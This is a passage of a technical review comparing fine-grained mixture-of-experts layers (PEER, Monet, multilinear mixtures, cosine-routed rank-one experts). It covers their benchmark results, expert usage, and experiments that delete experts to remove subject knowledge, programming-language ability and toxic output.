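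The formula gives only modest support for raising G as far as PEER does. For a model with a billion parameters, it predicts that raising G from 1 to 16 lowers the loss by 0.155. Raising G to 128, the number of experts that PEER selects, lowers the loss by another 0.027, and any further increase could lower it by at most 0.012 more. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula only to values of G between 1 and 16, so PEER is well outside the fitted range. By their definition, PEER's G is even higher than 128, because a feed-forward layer is usually 4d neurons wide and a PEER expert is one neuron wide.

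At G = 64, a small model with d = 256 got worse. Krajewski and colleagues saw this mainly when the router had more parameters than the active experts, and suggested that a different routing method might help. Product-key routing is one such method, and it shrinks the router by replacing a million keys with 2,048 half-length ones.

In PEER, increasing the number of selected experts from 32 to 512 generally lowered perplexity, with diminishing returns. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of granularity, because each additional expert also adds active parameters.

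### How well PEER predicts text

He compared four kinds of layer at equal training cost, with budgets of 6 × 10¹⁸ and 2 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. For each budget, the experiment varied the size of a dense model and shortened the training as the model grew, so that every run cost the same. It then repeated the runs with one feed-forward layer, the one in the middle of the network, replaced by one of three alternatives:

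- a mixture of 128 full-sized experts
- a product-key memory with 1,024² entries, eight heads and k = 32
- a PEER layer with 1,024² experts, eight heads and k = 16

The table gives the perplexity of the best model of each kind on five collections of text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. All the models were trained on C4, a collection of web pages.

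| Budget | Layer | C4 | Curation Corpus | Lambada | Pile | Wikitext |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10¹⁸ | Dense | 23.84 | 23.26 | 21.95 | 24.55 | 29.14 |
| | Mixture | 21.41 | 20.98 | 19.09 | 23.26 | 26.10 |
| | Product-key memory | 21.92 | 21.80 | 19.39 | 20.49 | 27.09 |
| | PEER | 20.63 | 20.68 | 17.65 | 19.01 | 25.48 |
| 2 × 10¹⁹ | Dense | 18.31 | 17.70 | 12.28 | 18.19 | 21.21 |
| | Mixture | 17.12 | 16.88 | 12.97 | 17.41 | 20.28 |
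| | Product-key memory | 17.36 | 17.03 | 11.18 | 16.34 | 20.26 |
| | PEER | 16.45 | 16.34 | 10.33 | 14.99 | 19.09 |

PEER has the lowest perplexity in every column, and on C4 it beats the mixture by about 4 percent at both budgets. He attributes the advantage over product-key memory to experts whose output depends on the input. Another possible explanation is that a PEER expert stores two vectors and a memory entry only one, so with a million of each, the PEER layer has about twice as many parameters.

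*Memory Layers at Scale* (Berges, Oğuz and colleagues, 2024) made a fairer comparison. It gave PEER 768² experts and the memory layer about a million values, so that their total parameters roughly matched, and trained models with 134 million to 1.3 billion base parameters on a trillion tokens. PEER then did about as well as a plain memory layer on question answering. In the largest models, PEER scored 12.3 percent on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, while the memory layer scored 9.8, a mixture of four experts 8.1 and the dense model 7.8. The memory layer was ahead on TriviaQA at the next size down. PEER's models still had 8 to 11 percent more parameters, so most of its lead over product-key memory in the original experiment may come from size.

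The advantage over ordinary mixtures is also uncertain. In *Ultra-Sparse Memory Network* (2024), a mixture that selects 2 of 32 experts averaged 31.6 on a set of benchmarks, while product-key memory with the same parameters and computation averaged 28.7. Berges and colleagues found that product-key memory did better, but their mixtures had only 4 to 16 experts and used one per token.

### Whether the experts are all in use

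A large pool helps little if the router keeps choosing the same few entries, as happened in the memory layers of Lample and colleagues. Their model had a million entries but used only 25.8 percent of them on the test text. Batch normalization of the queries, which rescales each component of the query to a common mean and spread, raised usage to 80.3 percent and lowered perplexity from 19.8 to 18.0.

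The structure of the keys mattered even more. Of 147,000 entries, the model used 99.6 percent with product keys and 10.1 percent when each entry had its own separate key. This is probably because hundreds of entries share each sub-key, so training updates a sub-key far more often than a key that belongs to a single entry.

He measured the same quantities for PEER by summing each expert's routing weights over the C4 validation text. An expert counts as used if its total is above zero. Unevenness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the experts' shares of the summed weight and equal shares, so it is zero if all experts have the same total. Each cell gives the value without batch normalization, then the value with it.

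| Experts N | Perplexity | Experts used (%) | Unevenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 23.47 / 23.47 | 100 / 100 | 0.45 / 0.30 |
| 65,536 | 22.61 / 22.55 | 100 / 100 | 0.63 / 0.44 |
| 262,144 | 21.54 / 21.47 | 100 / 100 | 0.97 / 0.66 |
| 1,048,576 | 20.73 / 20.64 | 99.8 / 100 | 1.52 / 1.06 |

Nearly every expert is used even without normalization, but an expert counts as used if it is selected just once in the whole validation text, so unevenness is the more informative measure. An unevenness of 1.06 corresponds to about 363,000 experts used equally, and 1.52 to about 229,000. Normalization therefore makes usage considerably more even but hardly changes the perplexity. Each fourfold increase in the size of the pool lowers the perplexity by about one point.

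### Speed, memory and later designs

PEER saves arithmetic, but fetching its selected experts from memory is slow because they are scattered across a very large table. Shi and colleagues report 73 milliseconds for PEER and 6.7 for OmniMoE, which also uses single-neuron experts and scores them by row and column. OmniMoE is faster because it groups the tokens that use the same experts, so the hardware loads each group of weights once. Alongside the experts, it also runs an ordinary dense network on every token. That would weaken any claim to interpretability, because part of the layer's output no longer comes from the dictionary.

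Wong, Goel and Boix-Adserà (2026), in *MoRE*, drop product keys. Their router compresses x to a short vector of r numbers and compares it with a separate short key for every expert. The router's computation still grows with N, but each expert adds only r multiplications instead of d. They report much less running time than PEER for the same active computation. They also prove that a large enough r lets the router select any set of k experts, which a single head with product keys cannot do. For fixed k, the required r grows only with the logarithm of N. *Mixture of Neuron Experts* (2025) instead selects ordinary experts with a router and then keeps only the most strongly activated neurons in each, which requires no additional router.

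Research on memory layers has mostly aimed to increase capacity, and some of its results conflict with what an interpretable dictionary would need. *UltraMemV2* (2025) reports that activating more values per token helps more than enlarging the table, which favours longer lists of active entries. *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (Zhao and Jones, 2026) lets the model rewrite its memory entries as it processes a document, so an entry's label could become wrong partway through.

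The largest obstacle to using PEER throughout a model is its size. At d = 2,048, a million experts with two vectors each have 4.3 billion parameters per layer, and each token uses about half a million of them. Park and colleagues calculate that a model with 1.3 billion active parameters would need another 103 billion for its experts. Sharing one table between layers reduces the number of parameters, but Berges and colleagues found that performance fell once they replaced more than about three feed-forward layers. UltraMemV2, however, has a memory layer in every block and performs as well as mixtures with eight active experts. The models He trained have a single PEER layer, so even if all its experts were monosemantic, every other feed-forward layer would still be dense. Park and colleagues designed Monet to have a comparable number of experts in every layer without storing each one separately.

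## Composing hundreds of thousands of experts from shared parts

PEER needs billions of parameters per layer because it stores every expert separately. Monet instead stores parts of experts and joins them in pairs. Park and colleagues give each layer two lists of 512 parts. Any part from the first list can join any part from the second, so the layer has 512 × 512 = 262,144 possible experts. They use this design in every feed-forward layer of their models, which have about 0.85, 1.4 and 4.1 billion parameters. They built two versions, which split the experts in different directions.

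### Any bottom half with any top half

The horizontal version of Monet cuts each expert between the weights that compute its m hidden activations and the weights that turn those activations into an output. It stores √N bottom halves, each with a matrix Uᵢ and an offset bᵢ, and √N top halves, each with a matrix Vⱼ and an offset cⱼ. Expert (i, j) joins bottom half i to top half j:

Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼaᵢ + cⱼ, with aᵢ = σ(Uᵢx + bᵢ).

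The activation function σ is a squared ReLU. All the halves together need √N(2md + m + d) parameters, whereas N separate experts would need N(2md + m + d). The 1.4-billion-parameter model has d = 2,048 and m = 16, so its experts use 34.6 million parameters per layer instead of the 17.7 billion that separate experts would need.

As in PEER, several heads each score the two lists separately. PEER then looks for the k pairs with the highest totals, but Monet skips that step and uses every pair made of a selected bottom half and a selected top half. Each list has its own softmax. Head h therefore has one set of weights pₕᵢ for the bottom halves, which add up to 1, and another set qₕⱼ for the top halves, which also add up to 1. The routing weight of expert (i, j) in that head is the product of the two, and the layer's output is

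y = Σₕ Σᵢ Σⱼ pₕᵢ qₕⱼ (Vⱼaᵢ + cⱼ).

Evaluating all the experts one by one would take about 17 billion multiplications per token. But aᵢ does not depend on j, and Vⱼ does not depend on i, so Park and colleagues reorder the sums:

y = Σⱼ Vⱼ (Σₕ qₕⱼ Σᵢ pₕᵢaᵢ) + Σⱼ cⱼ Σₕ qₕⱼ.

In this form the layer computes each bottom half once, mixes the resulting activations and applies each top half once, which takes about 34 million multiplications.

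An example layer with four experts shows that the two orders agree. It has two bottom halves, two top halves, one head, one hidden neuron per expert and no offsets. The two activations are 3 and 1, and the top halves write along (1, 0) and (0, 1). The table gives the weight of each half in brackets and the routing weights of the four experts.

| | Top half 1 (0.6) | Top half 2 (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
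| Bottom half 1 (0.75) | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Bottom half 2 (0.25) | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Adding up the experts gives

y = 0.45 × (3, 0) + 0.30 × (0, 3) + 0.15 × (1, 0) + 0.10 × (0, 1) = (1.5, 1.0).

In the new order, the layer first mixes the activations into 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.5, then multiplies the result by (0.6, 0.4) to get y = (1.5, 1.0).

Unlike an ordinary mixture, Monet saves no computation compared with a dense layer, because the reordered sum covers every half, including those with a weight of zero. The 512 blocks of 16 neurons also have about as many weights as an ordinary feed-forward layer with 4d = 8,192 neurons. If bottom half i could pair only with top half i, Monet would be a dense layer whose neurons the router switches on and off in blocks of 16. Monet differs from that layer because it can send the activations of one block through the output weights of another.

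### Left and right parts

The vertical version splits both the hidden neurons and the output coordinates down the middle. Left part i supplies the first m/2 hidden neurons and all the weights that write to the first d/2 output coordinates. Right part j supplies the rest. If lᵢ and rⱼ are the activations of the two groups of neurons, the output of expert (i, j) is

- first d/2 coordinates: Aᵢlᵢ + Bᵢrⱼ + sᵢ
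- last d/2 coordinates: Cⱼlᵢ + Dⱼrⱼ + tⱼ

Here A, B, C and D are matrices of size d/2 × m/2, and s and t are offsets. This version has the same number of parameters as the horizontal version.

The weighted sum of all the experts splits into six sums, one for each term, and each simplifies. The term Aᵢlᵢ does not involve j, and each head's weights for the right parts add up to 1, so its sum is Σᵢ (Σₕ pₕᵢ) Aᵢlᵢ. The term Bᵢrⱼ involves both parts, and its sum becomes Σᵢ Bᵢ (Σₕ pₕᵢ Σⱼ qₕⱼrⱼ), much as in the horizontal version.

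A left part therefore contributes Aᵢlᵢ whichever right part joins it, and the same is true of a right part's contribution, Dⱼrⱼ. Half of the output weights work like those of an ordinary mixture with 512 left and 512 right parts, and only the B and C terms depend on the combination. The figure of 262,144 experts is therefore somewhat less impressive for the vertical version.

It may also explain why the vertical version does better on benchmarks. In the horizontal version, each head mixes the activations of its selected bottom halves into a single set of m numbers before any top half uses them. With eight heads and m = 16, only 128 numbers per token pass from the bottom halves to the top halves. The A and D terms avoid this bottleneck.

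### Routing without sorting

Selecting the k highest scores requires sorting, which is slow on hardware designed to do many identical operations in parallel. Park and colleagues use a cutoff instead. They apply batch normalization to the router's scores so that the scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, the cutoff determines what share of them pass. A cutoff of 1.53, for example, keeps about 32 of 512 parts, because 6.25 percent of a normal distribution lies above that value. The router can compare each score with the cutoff independently, and it applies the softmax to those that pass. The idea comes from BatchTopK, a kind of sparse autoencoder that fixes the average number of active latents over a batch rather than the number for each token.

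As a result, some tokens have many more active experts than others. In an example published with their code, Park and colleagues run the 1.4-billion-parameter vertical model on "City and County of San Francisco" and count the experts whose weights, summed over all heads, exceed 0.01. In the first group of layers, "of" has 11 such experts, "and" has 16, "Francisco" has 67 and "County" has 102. A list of 102 experts is long for a human reader, even though it is a tiny fraction of 262,144.

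Scoring the parts takes extra computation. Each router serves four successive layers, so the 24-layer model has six routers, and a forward pass takes about 8 percent more computation than in the dense model. Using a router for every layer raises the extra computation to 29 percent and adds 302 million parameters, but it improves the average benchmark score with five worked examples in the prompt only from 0.510 to 0.511.

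Because the four layers in a group share a router, expert (i, j) has the same routing weight in all four, but its matrices differ in each. A label based on the tokens routed to that expert therefore applies to four different networks, which may process those tokens in unrelated ways.

### Benchmark results

For comparison, Park and colleagues trained dense models with the widely used LLaMA transformer architecture on the same 100 billion tokens of educational web text. The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks of knowledge and commonsense reasoning, with no worked examples in the prompt (zero-shot) and with five (five-shot).

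| Parameters, dense / Monet | Setting | Dense | Monet, horizontal | Monet, vertical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 770M / 850M | Zero-shot | 0.463 | 0.446 | 0.453 |
| | Five-shot | 0.492 | 0.466 | 0.485 |
| 1.3B / 1.4B | Zero-shot | 0.484 | 0.463 | 0.478 |
| | Five-shot | 0.518 | 0.487 | 0.510 |
| 3.8B / 4.1B | Zero-shot | 0.520 | 0.503 | 0.511 |
| | Five-shot | 0.567 | 0.535 | 0.550 |

The dense model is ahead in every row, although Monet's vertical version is close behind. Park and colleagues call the performance competitive, which seems fair for the vertical version, but Monet also has more parameters. In the middle pair, the dense model has 1.345 billion and Monet has 1.465 billion, about 9 percent more, mostly because of the routers. The gap in performance doesn't shrink as the models grow. For the vertical version, it is 0.010, 0.006 and 0.009 without worked examples, and 0.007, 0.008 and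 0.017 with five.

A dense model is also a lenient baseline, because mixtures of experts normally outperform dense models that use the same computation. After 100 billion training tokens, OLMoE averaged 0.502 without worked examples, compared with 0.478 for the vertical version of Monet with a similar number of active parameters. The comparison is rough, since OLMoE has nearly five times as many total parameters and was trained on different text, but it suggests that choosing Monet over an ordinary mixture sacrifices more performance than the table shows.

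### What the experts respond to

As initial evidence for monosemantic experts, Park and colleagues list the tokens in ordinary web text on which particular experts had their highest routing weights. One expert in the 1.4-billion-parameter model responds to US states. Its tokens are spelled quite differently and include "Va", "York" in "New York", "Mexico" in "New Mexico" and an "O" in "COLORADO". In the largest model, an expert for electromagnetism responds most strongly to the last syllables of "Maxwell" and "Einstein".

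In the same group of layers, expert 54,136 responds to the token "Bay" in words such as "Bayesian", and expert 48,936 responds to it in "Bay Area". Park and colleagues conclude that the experts respond to context and not only vocabulary. The first expert supports this conclusion well, because all ten of its listed tokens begin a word derived from "Bayes". The second is less clear, because only three of its ten tokens are "Bay". The other seven are "Water", in names such as "San Diego County Water Authority" and "Portland Water Bureau". This expert could represent something broader than its label, "Bay Areas", such as regions and their public bodies, or it could be polysemantic.

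A version trained on code has an expert for strings of text, which is active in several programming contexts. Eight of its nine listed tokens plausibly fit the label, and the ninth is an ampersand after the name of a clock object. Park and colleagues also fine-tuned a chat version of the model on images without changing its router. They found experts that responded to the same colour or setting, such as purple or a body of water, in both text and pictures.

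Park and colleagues also had the chat model describe its own experts. They averaged the embeddings (the model's input vectors) of the tokens that activate an expert, put the average in place of a word, and asked the model what the word meant. For an expert that responds to "cartilage", the published answers describe a protective membrane, a covering layer, a gelatinous substance and a tough outer layer of cells. These are the right kind of thing, but none identifies cartilage. The answers for an expert labelled "Expertise" range from a person with a valuable skill to a member of any group.

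These examples show that some experts are coherent, but not how many of the 262,144 are. They also come from the top of each expert's range, and Paulo and colleagues found that examples chosen this way can be misleading. Park and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the quality of such descriptions is an open problem. Their quantitative evidence comes from deleting experts.

### How far the experts are independent

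Each half belongs to 512 experts. In the horizontal version, all experts with the same bottom half have the same hidden activations because they use the same neurons. The layer has only 8,192 hidden neurons for its 262,144 experts. If the router wrongly selects a PEER expert, that expert's neuron can still be inactive because it has its own input weights, whereas a Monet expert's neurons can be inactive only if they are also inactive for the 511 other experts that share its bottom half.

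The routing weights are linked too. In the four-expert example, suppose the token needs experts (1, 1) and (2, 2). To select them, the head has to select both bottom halves and both top halves, which also selects (1, 2) and (2, 1). These unwanted experts have weights of 0.30 and 0.15, both higher than the 0.10 for (2, 2). As in PEER's grid, better scores can't fix this, because the product of the two wanted experts' weights always equals the product of the two unwanted experts' weights.

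Additional heads help, as they do in PEER, but eight heads can separate only a limited number of experts. Each head's weights form a table of products, which has rank 1, so the sum over eight heads has rank at most 8. Giving weight to only nine experts, each in a different row and column, would require rank 9. Some of the 102 experts active on "County" may therefore be by-products of selecting the others.

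Building experts from shared parts makes it harder to interpret a coherent list of tokens. An expert's routing weight is high only if both of its parts have high weights in the same head, so it works like two conditions combined. Suppose one part responds to place names and chess openings, and the other to place names and recipes. Both parts are polysemantic, but their pair would look like a clean detector of place names. Such a pair might still be a useful unit for a reader, but the model would have far fewer independent concepts than pairs, since a group of layers has only 8,192 separate scores (two lists of 512 for each of eight heads).

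The two "Bay" experts do not settle the matter. If the numbering runs row by row, as it does in the published example, they are (95, 296) and (105, 376) and share no parts. A more informative test would compare experts in the same row, or check whether descriptions of pairs predict activity better than descriptions of single parts.

Yang and colleagues hypothesize that experts have to function independently to be interpretable, and that product keys make their routing weights interdependent. They trained models on records of chess games, where the state of the board provides known features to look for, and scored how well individual hidden units matched properties of the board. Horizontal Monet (0.312), vertical Monet (0.283) and PEER (0.323), which all use product keys, scored below the dense model (0.356), while an ordinary mixture that runs two of its eight experts scored above it (0.424).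 The three designs with product keys also scored below the dense model on how well their units recover the board.

The pattern fits their hypothesis, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of product keys, because all three designs also have very many small experts, while the better mixtures have eight large ones. The models may also have differed in width, and Yang and colleagues found that wider layers score higher. They matched the models by active parameters, and a mixture that runs two of its eight experts has four times as many hidden neurons as it runs. Monet runs all its parts, so it had no such advantage if Yang and colleagues counted all of them as active. They also scored hidden neurons multiplied by routing weights, whereas Park and colleagues make their claim about whole experts.

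Monet's paper predates this criticism and does not answer it directly, but it argues that the model's experts hold separate knowledge, on the grounds that deleting those for one subject mostly left the others intact. This would be evidence that groups of experts are separable, but it wouldn't show that each pair within a group has its own meaning.

### Experts as recipes for shared components

Another design shares parts between experts but gives each expert its own routing score. Oldfield, Georgopoulos and colleagues introduced it in *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024). Each expert is a single matrix Wₙ with no hidden neurons, and the layer's output is

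y = Σₙ gₙWₙx, summed over all N experts.

The router computes the routing weights gₙ with entmax, a relative of softmax that can set weights to exactly zero. It doesn't need a hard top-k selection, and Oldfield and colleagues found that it didn't need a load-balancing loss either.

Storing all the matrices would be expensive, so the simpler of their two versions builds them from R shared components. Component r reads one number from the input, uᵣᵀx, and writes it along a vector vᵣ. Each expert has its own list of strengths cₙᵣ for combining the components:

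Wₙ = Σᵣ cₙᵣ vᵣuᵣᵀ.

Substituting this into the first formula and changing the order of the sums gives

y = Σᵣ (Σₙ gₙcₙᵣ)(uᵣᵀx) vᵣ.

The layer never has to construct the matrices Wₙ. It computes one number per component, multiplies it by a strength that depends on the active experts, and adds up the components' output vectors, scaled by these products. This has the same form as a gated layer with R neurons in which the experts control the gates. For example, with 256 experts, 768 inputs and outputs, and R = 512, the components and strengths have 0.9 million parameters, compared with 151 million for separate matrices. A second version, which uses a tensor ring factorization, needs only 16 more parameters for each additional expert's matrix at the paper's settings.

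The three designs differ in what their experts share.

| Design | Routing score | Weights of the expert |
|---|---|---|
| PEER | sum of a row score and a column score | its own |
| Monet | separate scores for its two parts | two parts, each shared by 512 experts |
| Multilinear mixture | its own | its own combination of components shared by all |

The multilinear mixture can select two experts without selecting any others, so it avoids the problem that Yang and colleagues suspect in product keys. But the experts' outputs still come from the same R components, so one component may contribute to many unrelated experts.

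Park and colleagues object that the number of parameters grows in proportion to N. In the tensor-ring version, this is mainly a problem for the router, which needs a separate key for every expert. With 262,144 experts and d = 2,048, the keys would take 537 million parameters per layer, while the matrices would add only 4.2 million. Oldfield and colleagues aim for tens of thousands of experts instead.

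Oldfield and colleagues tested specialization mainly on images. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, to classify ImageNet photographs, and compared layers with 32 and 256 experts. For each expert, they looked at randomly chosen images on which its routing weight was at least 0.5. This is a better check than showing only the strongest images, as Park and colleagues did. With 32 experts, some handled unrelated subjects, and one received alligators, limousines and a quilt. With 256, many handled a single class or a broader category. They also intervened on individual experts and report that adding experts made the layer more modular, with experts that mattered for specific classes.

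The classification task makes this result more likely. Every ImageNet photograph has a class label and the model is trained to separate the classes, so experts that correspond to those classes are useful. A language model is trained to predict the next token and has no comparable list of concepts. Oldfield and colleagues also trained language and vision models from scratch with a multilinear mixture in every block, and these were about as accurate as dense models with the same number of parameters. But the models had at most about 100 million parameters, and the evidence that their experts specialize comes from inspecting examples.

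## Deleting or boosting experts to test what they hold

Monet's expert for electromagnetism had its highest routing weights on the last syllables of "Maxwell" and "Einstein". The expert may supply facts about electromagnetism, or it may only make "'s equations" more likely after "Maxwell". A list of its top tokens can't distinguish between these possibilities, because it shows when the router selects the expert, not what the expert adds to the residual stream. It also doesn't show whether other experts hold the same facts.

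Researchers can test what an expert holds more directly by deleting or boosting it and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. If the physics score falls after a deletion, the expert contributed something to the model's physics answers. But damage to almost any part of a network can lower its scores, so the result means little unless the researchers also measure how far scores on other subjects fall, and how far the physics score falls when they delete different experts that are just as active on physics questions.

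Park and colleagues deleted groups of Monet's experts to remove the model's knowledge of academic subjects and programming languages, and to stop it from producing toxic language.

### Deleting a pair whose halves are shared

Each part of a Monet expert belongs to 512 experts, so setting a part's routing weight to zero would delete all of them. According to one of Monet's authors, the team instead multiplied the parts' weights to get a separate routing weight for each of the 262,144 pairs. They then set the unwanted weights to zero and computed the layer without its usual shortcut, using more memory and computation.

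In the earlier example with four experts, the layer's output was (1.5, 1.0). Expert (1, 2) contributed 0.30 × (0, 3) = (0, 0.9), so deleting it leaves (1.5, 0.1). Bottom half 1 still runs as part of expert (1, 1), and top half 2 still runs as part of expert (2, 2).

Deleting many pairs can amount to deleting a much smaller number of parts. For history, Park and colleagues deleted between 10,900 and 24,400 pairs per group of four layers. The average, about 19,700, equals about 38 complete rows of the grid. If most of these pairs lie in the same rows or columns, the model may store its knowledge of history in a few dozen parts rather than in thousands of separate experts. Park and colleagues do not report how the deleted pairs were spread over the grid.

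### Academic subjects

The first study used MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question. Park and colleagues grouped its 57 subjects into 14 domains and assigned an expert to a domain if its routing weight there was at least twice its weight in any other domain. About a third of the experts in the 1.4-billion-parameter model were assigned to a domain. They then deleted one domain's experts at a time, on average 2.2 percent of all experts, and repeated the whole test.

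On average, each deletion lowered the score in the targeted domain by 2.7 points and the scores in the other domains by only 0.2. The table shows six of the 14 domains.

| Domain | Experts deleted (%) | Score before | Score after | Average change in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 1.9 | 29.6 | 24.1 | −0.3 |
| Biology | 2.5 | 40.5 | 35.8 | −0.4 |
| Engineering | 1.5 | 33.8 | 29.7 | −0.1 |
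| Mathematics | 1.1 | 25.3 | 22.2 | 0.0 |
| History | 7.5 | 39.3 | 37.2 | −0.2 |
| Other | 0.7 | 37.2 | 36.9 | 0.0 |

These drops are small, partly because Monet averaged only about 35 points before any deletion, and guessing yields 25. In chemistry, the deletion removed the whole margin above chance. In mathematics there was no clear margin to begin with, so the drop of 3.1 points is unlikely to reflect lost knowledge. There are only 145 engineering questions, so the drop of 4.1 points amounts to six questions. History lost only 2 of its 14 points above chance, although Park and colleagues deleted more experts for it than for any other domain, so most of what the model uses to answer history questions must lie outside the deleted experts.

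The selection rule also makes some selectivity unavoidable. A biology expert has at most half as much routing weight in any other domain, so deleting it changes the layer's output more on biology questions, whatever the expert contains. The missing comparison, deleting unspecialized experts with the same total weight on biology questions, matters because it might lower the biology score just as far. The result would then not be evidence about biology experts in particular.

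Some of the experts that met the rule don't appear to store subject knowledge. One that Park and colleagues list under biology responds to "tort" in "tortoise", but also in "tortured" and "tortilla". One listed under economics responds to "Ob" in "Obama" and to "Ins" in "Insider", "Inspector" and "Insulate". Others fit their subjects better, such as a biology expert for plants and an economics expert for currencies. Deleting an expert that responds to word fragments could lower a score by making words with those fragments harder to process, without removing any facts about the subject. Park and colleagues call the procedure unlearning, but they did not test whether rephrased questions or brief retraining would recover the lost answers.

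### The same test on other models

Park and colleagues repeated the deletions on three other models. In a dense model of similar size, they suppressed about 6 percent of the hidden neurons per domain. In OLMoE, they deleted whole experts. In Gemma 2, a dense Google model with two billion parameters, they suppressed latents of published sparse autoencoders, using 262,000 latents to match Monet's number of experts. The averages over all 14 deletions follow.

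| Model | Unit deleted | Change in the target domain | Change in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monet | pairs of parts | −2.7 | −0.2 |
| Dense | hidden neurons | −2.2 | −1.1 |
| OLMoE | whole experts | −4.9 | −2.2 |
| Gemma 2 | autoencoder latents | −4.2 | −4.0 |

Monet's deletions are clearly the most selective, but none of the three comparisons is closely matched. Inserting the autoencoders into Gemma 2 lowers its scores by 3.9 points before anyone suppresses any latents, because the model then works with imperfect reconstructions. From that lower starting point, suppressing a domain's latents changed the score in that domain by only 0.3 points on average. The drop therefore comes mainly from the reconstruction. Suppressing latents chosen this way had almost no effect, so the result isn't evidence that the latents mix subjects.

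No expert in OLMoE met Monet's rule for any domain, because each expert's routing weight was spread evenly over the domains. This suggests that an ordinary mixture does not divide its experts by academic subject. But the rule is easier for Monet's pairs to meet, because their weights are products. If two parts each have 1.5 times as much weight on history as on any other domain, and the two weights vary independently within each domain, their pair has 2.25 times as much and qualifies, although neither part would on its own.

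Park and colleagues used a different rule for OLMoE, assigning experts to domains by how often they had the highest routing weight there. OLMoE's experts are also far coarser, with only dozens per layer. Each is a sizeable network, while the Monet experts here have 16 hidden neurons each. Even so, removing OLMoE's computer science experts was very selective, lowering the computer science score by 9.5 points and the others by 0.4 on average. No deletion in Monet lowered the score in its target domain by as much.

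### Programming languages

The results for programming languages are much stronger. Park and colleagues applied the same twofold rule to the version of Monet trained on code, using the six languages in which the model did best. They measured pass@100, the percentage of problems for which at least one of 100 attempts passes the tests.

| Language | Experts deleted (%) | Score before | Score after | Average change in the other five |
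|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 3.6 | 31.6 | 1.1 | −1.1 |
| PHP | 3.4 | 28.2 | 1.6 | −1.1 |
| Java | 5.2 | 28.7 | 8.4 | −1.8 |
| Lua | 3.1 | 17.0 | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| C++ | 4.1 | 27.4 | 12.2 | −1.8 |
| JavaScript | 11.1 | 30.4 | 21.3 | −1.4 |

When Park and colleagues delete the Python experts, the Python score falls by 30.6 points to nearly zero, while the other languages lose about one point on average. The largest side effect in the study is a 5.3-point loss in Python when they delete the Java experts. Deleting the JavaScript experts leaves most of the JavaScript score intact, although this was by far the largest deletion.

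Asked to complete a Python function after the deletion, the model once wrote a shell script that starts a web server, and another time wrapped Python-style print statements in the main function of a C program. One of the Python experts responds to "from" at the start of an import line, and another to the punctuation before a call to a string method. The deleted experts therefore appear to handle Python's syntax, and a program with the wrong syntax fails every test, even if the model could still work out how to solve the problem. The study gives good evidence that Monet separates the written forms of programming languages, but it doesn't show whether Monet also separates knowledge of what programs do.

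A programming language is probably also an easier target than an academic subject. Nearly every token in a Python file belongs to Python, which has its own keywords and punctuation, while most words in a biology question also occur in other subjects.

### Toxic language

For toxicity, Park and colleagues used a correlation instead of the twofold rule to choose which experts to delete. They ran the model on toxic prompts, correlated each expert's routing weight with a toxicity score, and deleted every expert whose correlation exceeded a threshold. They then had the model continue 1,200 provocative prompts 25 times each. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring above 0.5.

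| Correlation threshold | Experts deleted (%) | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.795 | 0.926 | 0.478 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.767 | 0.909 | 0.479 |
| 0.1 | 4.1 | 0.657 | 0.768 | 0.478 |
| 0.05 | 14.4 | 0.552 | 0.564 | 0.467 |

Deleting 4.1 percent of the experts reduces toxicity without measurably lowering the score on the eight benchmarks, but 77 percent of the prompts still lead to at least one toxic continuation. Larger deletions start to lower the benchmark score. On a second set of prompts, ToxiGen, deleting 5.4 percent of the experts lowers the score for hateful text from 0.642 to 0.504 and the benchmark average from 0.478 to 0.473.

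The published examples again suggest that these experts respond to vocabulary. One responds to the first letters of "idiot", but also to those of "idolatrous". Another responds to "damn", even in harmless praise such as "pretty damn good". A third responds to "diseases", "cancers" and "infections" in health advice, yet its correlation with toxicity is 0.34, close to the "idiot" expert's 0.35 and above all three thresholds. Deleting these experts lowers the toxicity score by making certain words less likely, but a model can express contempt without those words.

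### Boosting and rewriting single-neuron experts

Boosting one Monet expert is awkward for the same reason as deleting one, because raising the weight of either part also boosts the other experts that use that part. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) boosted, blocked and rewrote single experts that share no parts. Each expert has one hidden neuron, as in PEER. They call these experts rank-one because each reads along one direction, u, and writes along one direction, v.

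The router compresses the residual-stream vector x to 64 numbers with a learned matrix P and scales the result to length 1. Every expert has a learned vector cᵢ of length 1 in the same space, called its centroid, and its score is

sᵢ = 30 p·cᵢ, with p = Px / ‖Px‖.

The dot product of two vectors of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, so the router selects the experts whose centroids are closest in direction to the token. The models are small, with eight layers of 1,024 experts and 76 to 84 million parameters in total. Ternovtsii and Bilak trained them on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

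In a companion paper, *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) measured how well these models predict text with five variants of the cosine router. Some variants select 12 experts at once. Others select four, add their outputs and route again, sometimes three or more times. Across 15 training runs, all five variants were statistically equivalent to within one point of perplexity.

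| Layer | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Cosine routing, five variants | 33.9 to 34.7 |
| Random centroids, never trained | 35.0 |
| Fixed assignment by position in the text | 36.0 |
| Standard linear router | 32.8 |
| Dense layer with 12 neurons | 34.5 |
| Dense layer with as many parameters as the mixture | 29.4 |

Even with a router that learns nothing, a model does only one or two points worse, although Ternovtsii and Bilak tried each of those routers only once. If prediction depends so little on which tokens reach which expert, training does little to make the router sort tokens by concept. The mixtures with cosine routing do about as well as a dense layer with 12 neurons, which uses the same amount of computation in its neurons. The mixture with a linear router beats that dense layer by less than two points. The dense model with equal parameters uses about 93 times as much computation in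 its feed-forward layers, so its large lead is less surprising. Still, most of the interpretability results come from the models with cosine routing, which gain almost nothing from their pool of experts.

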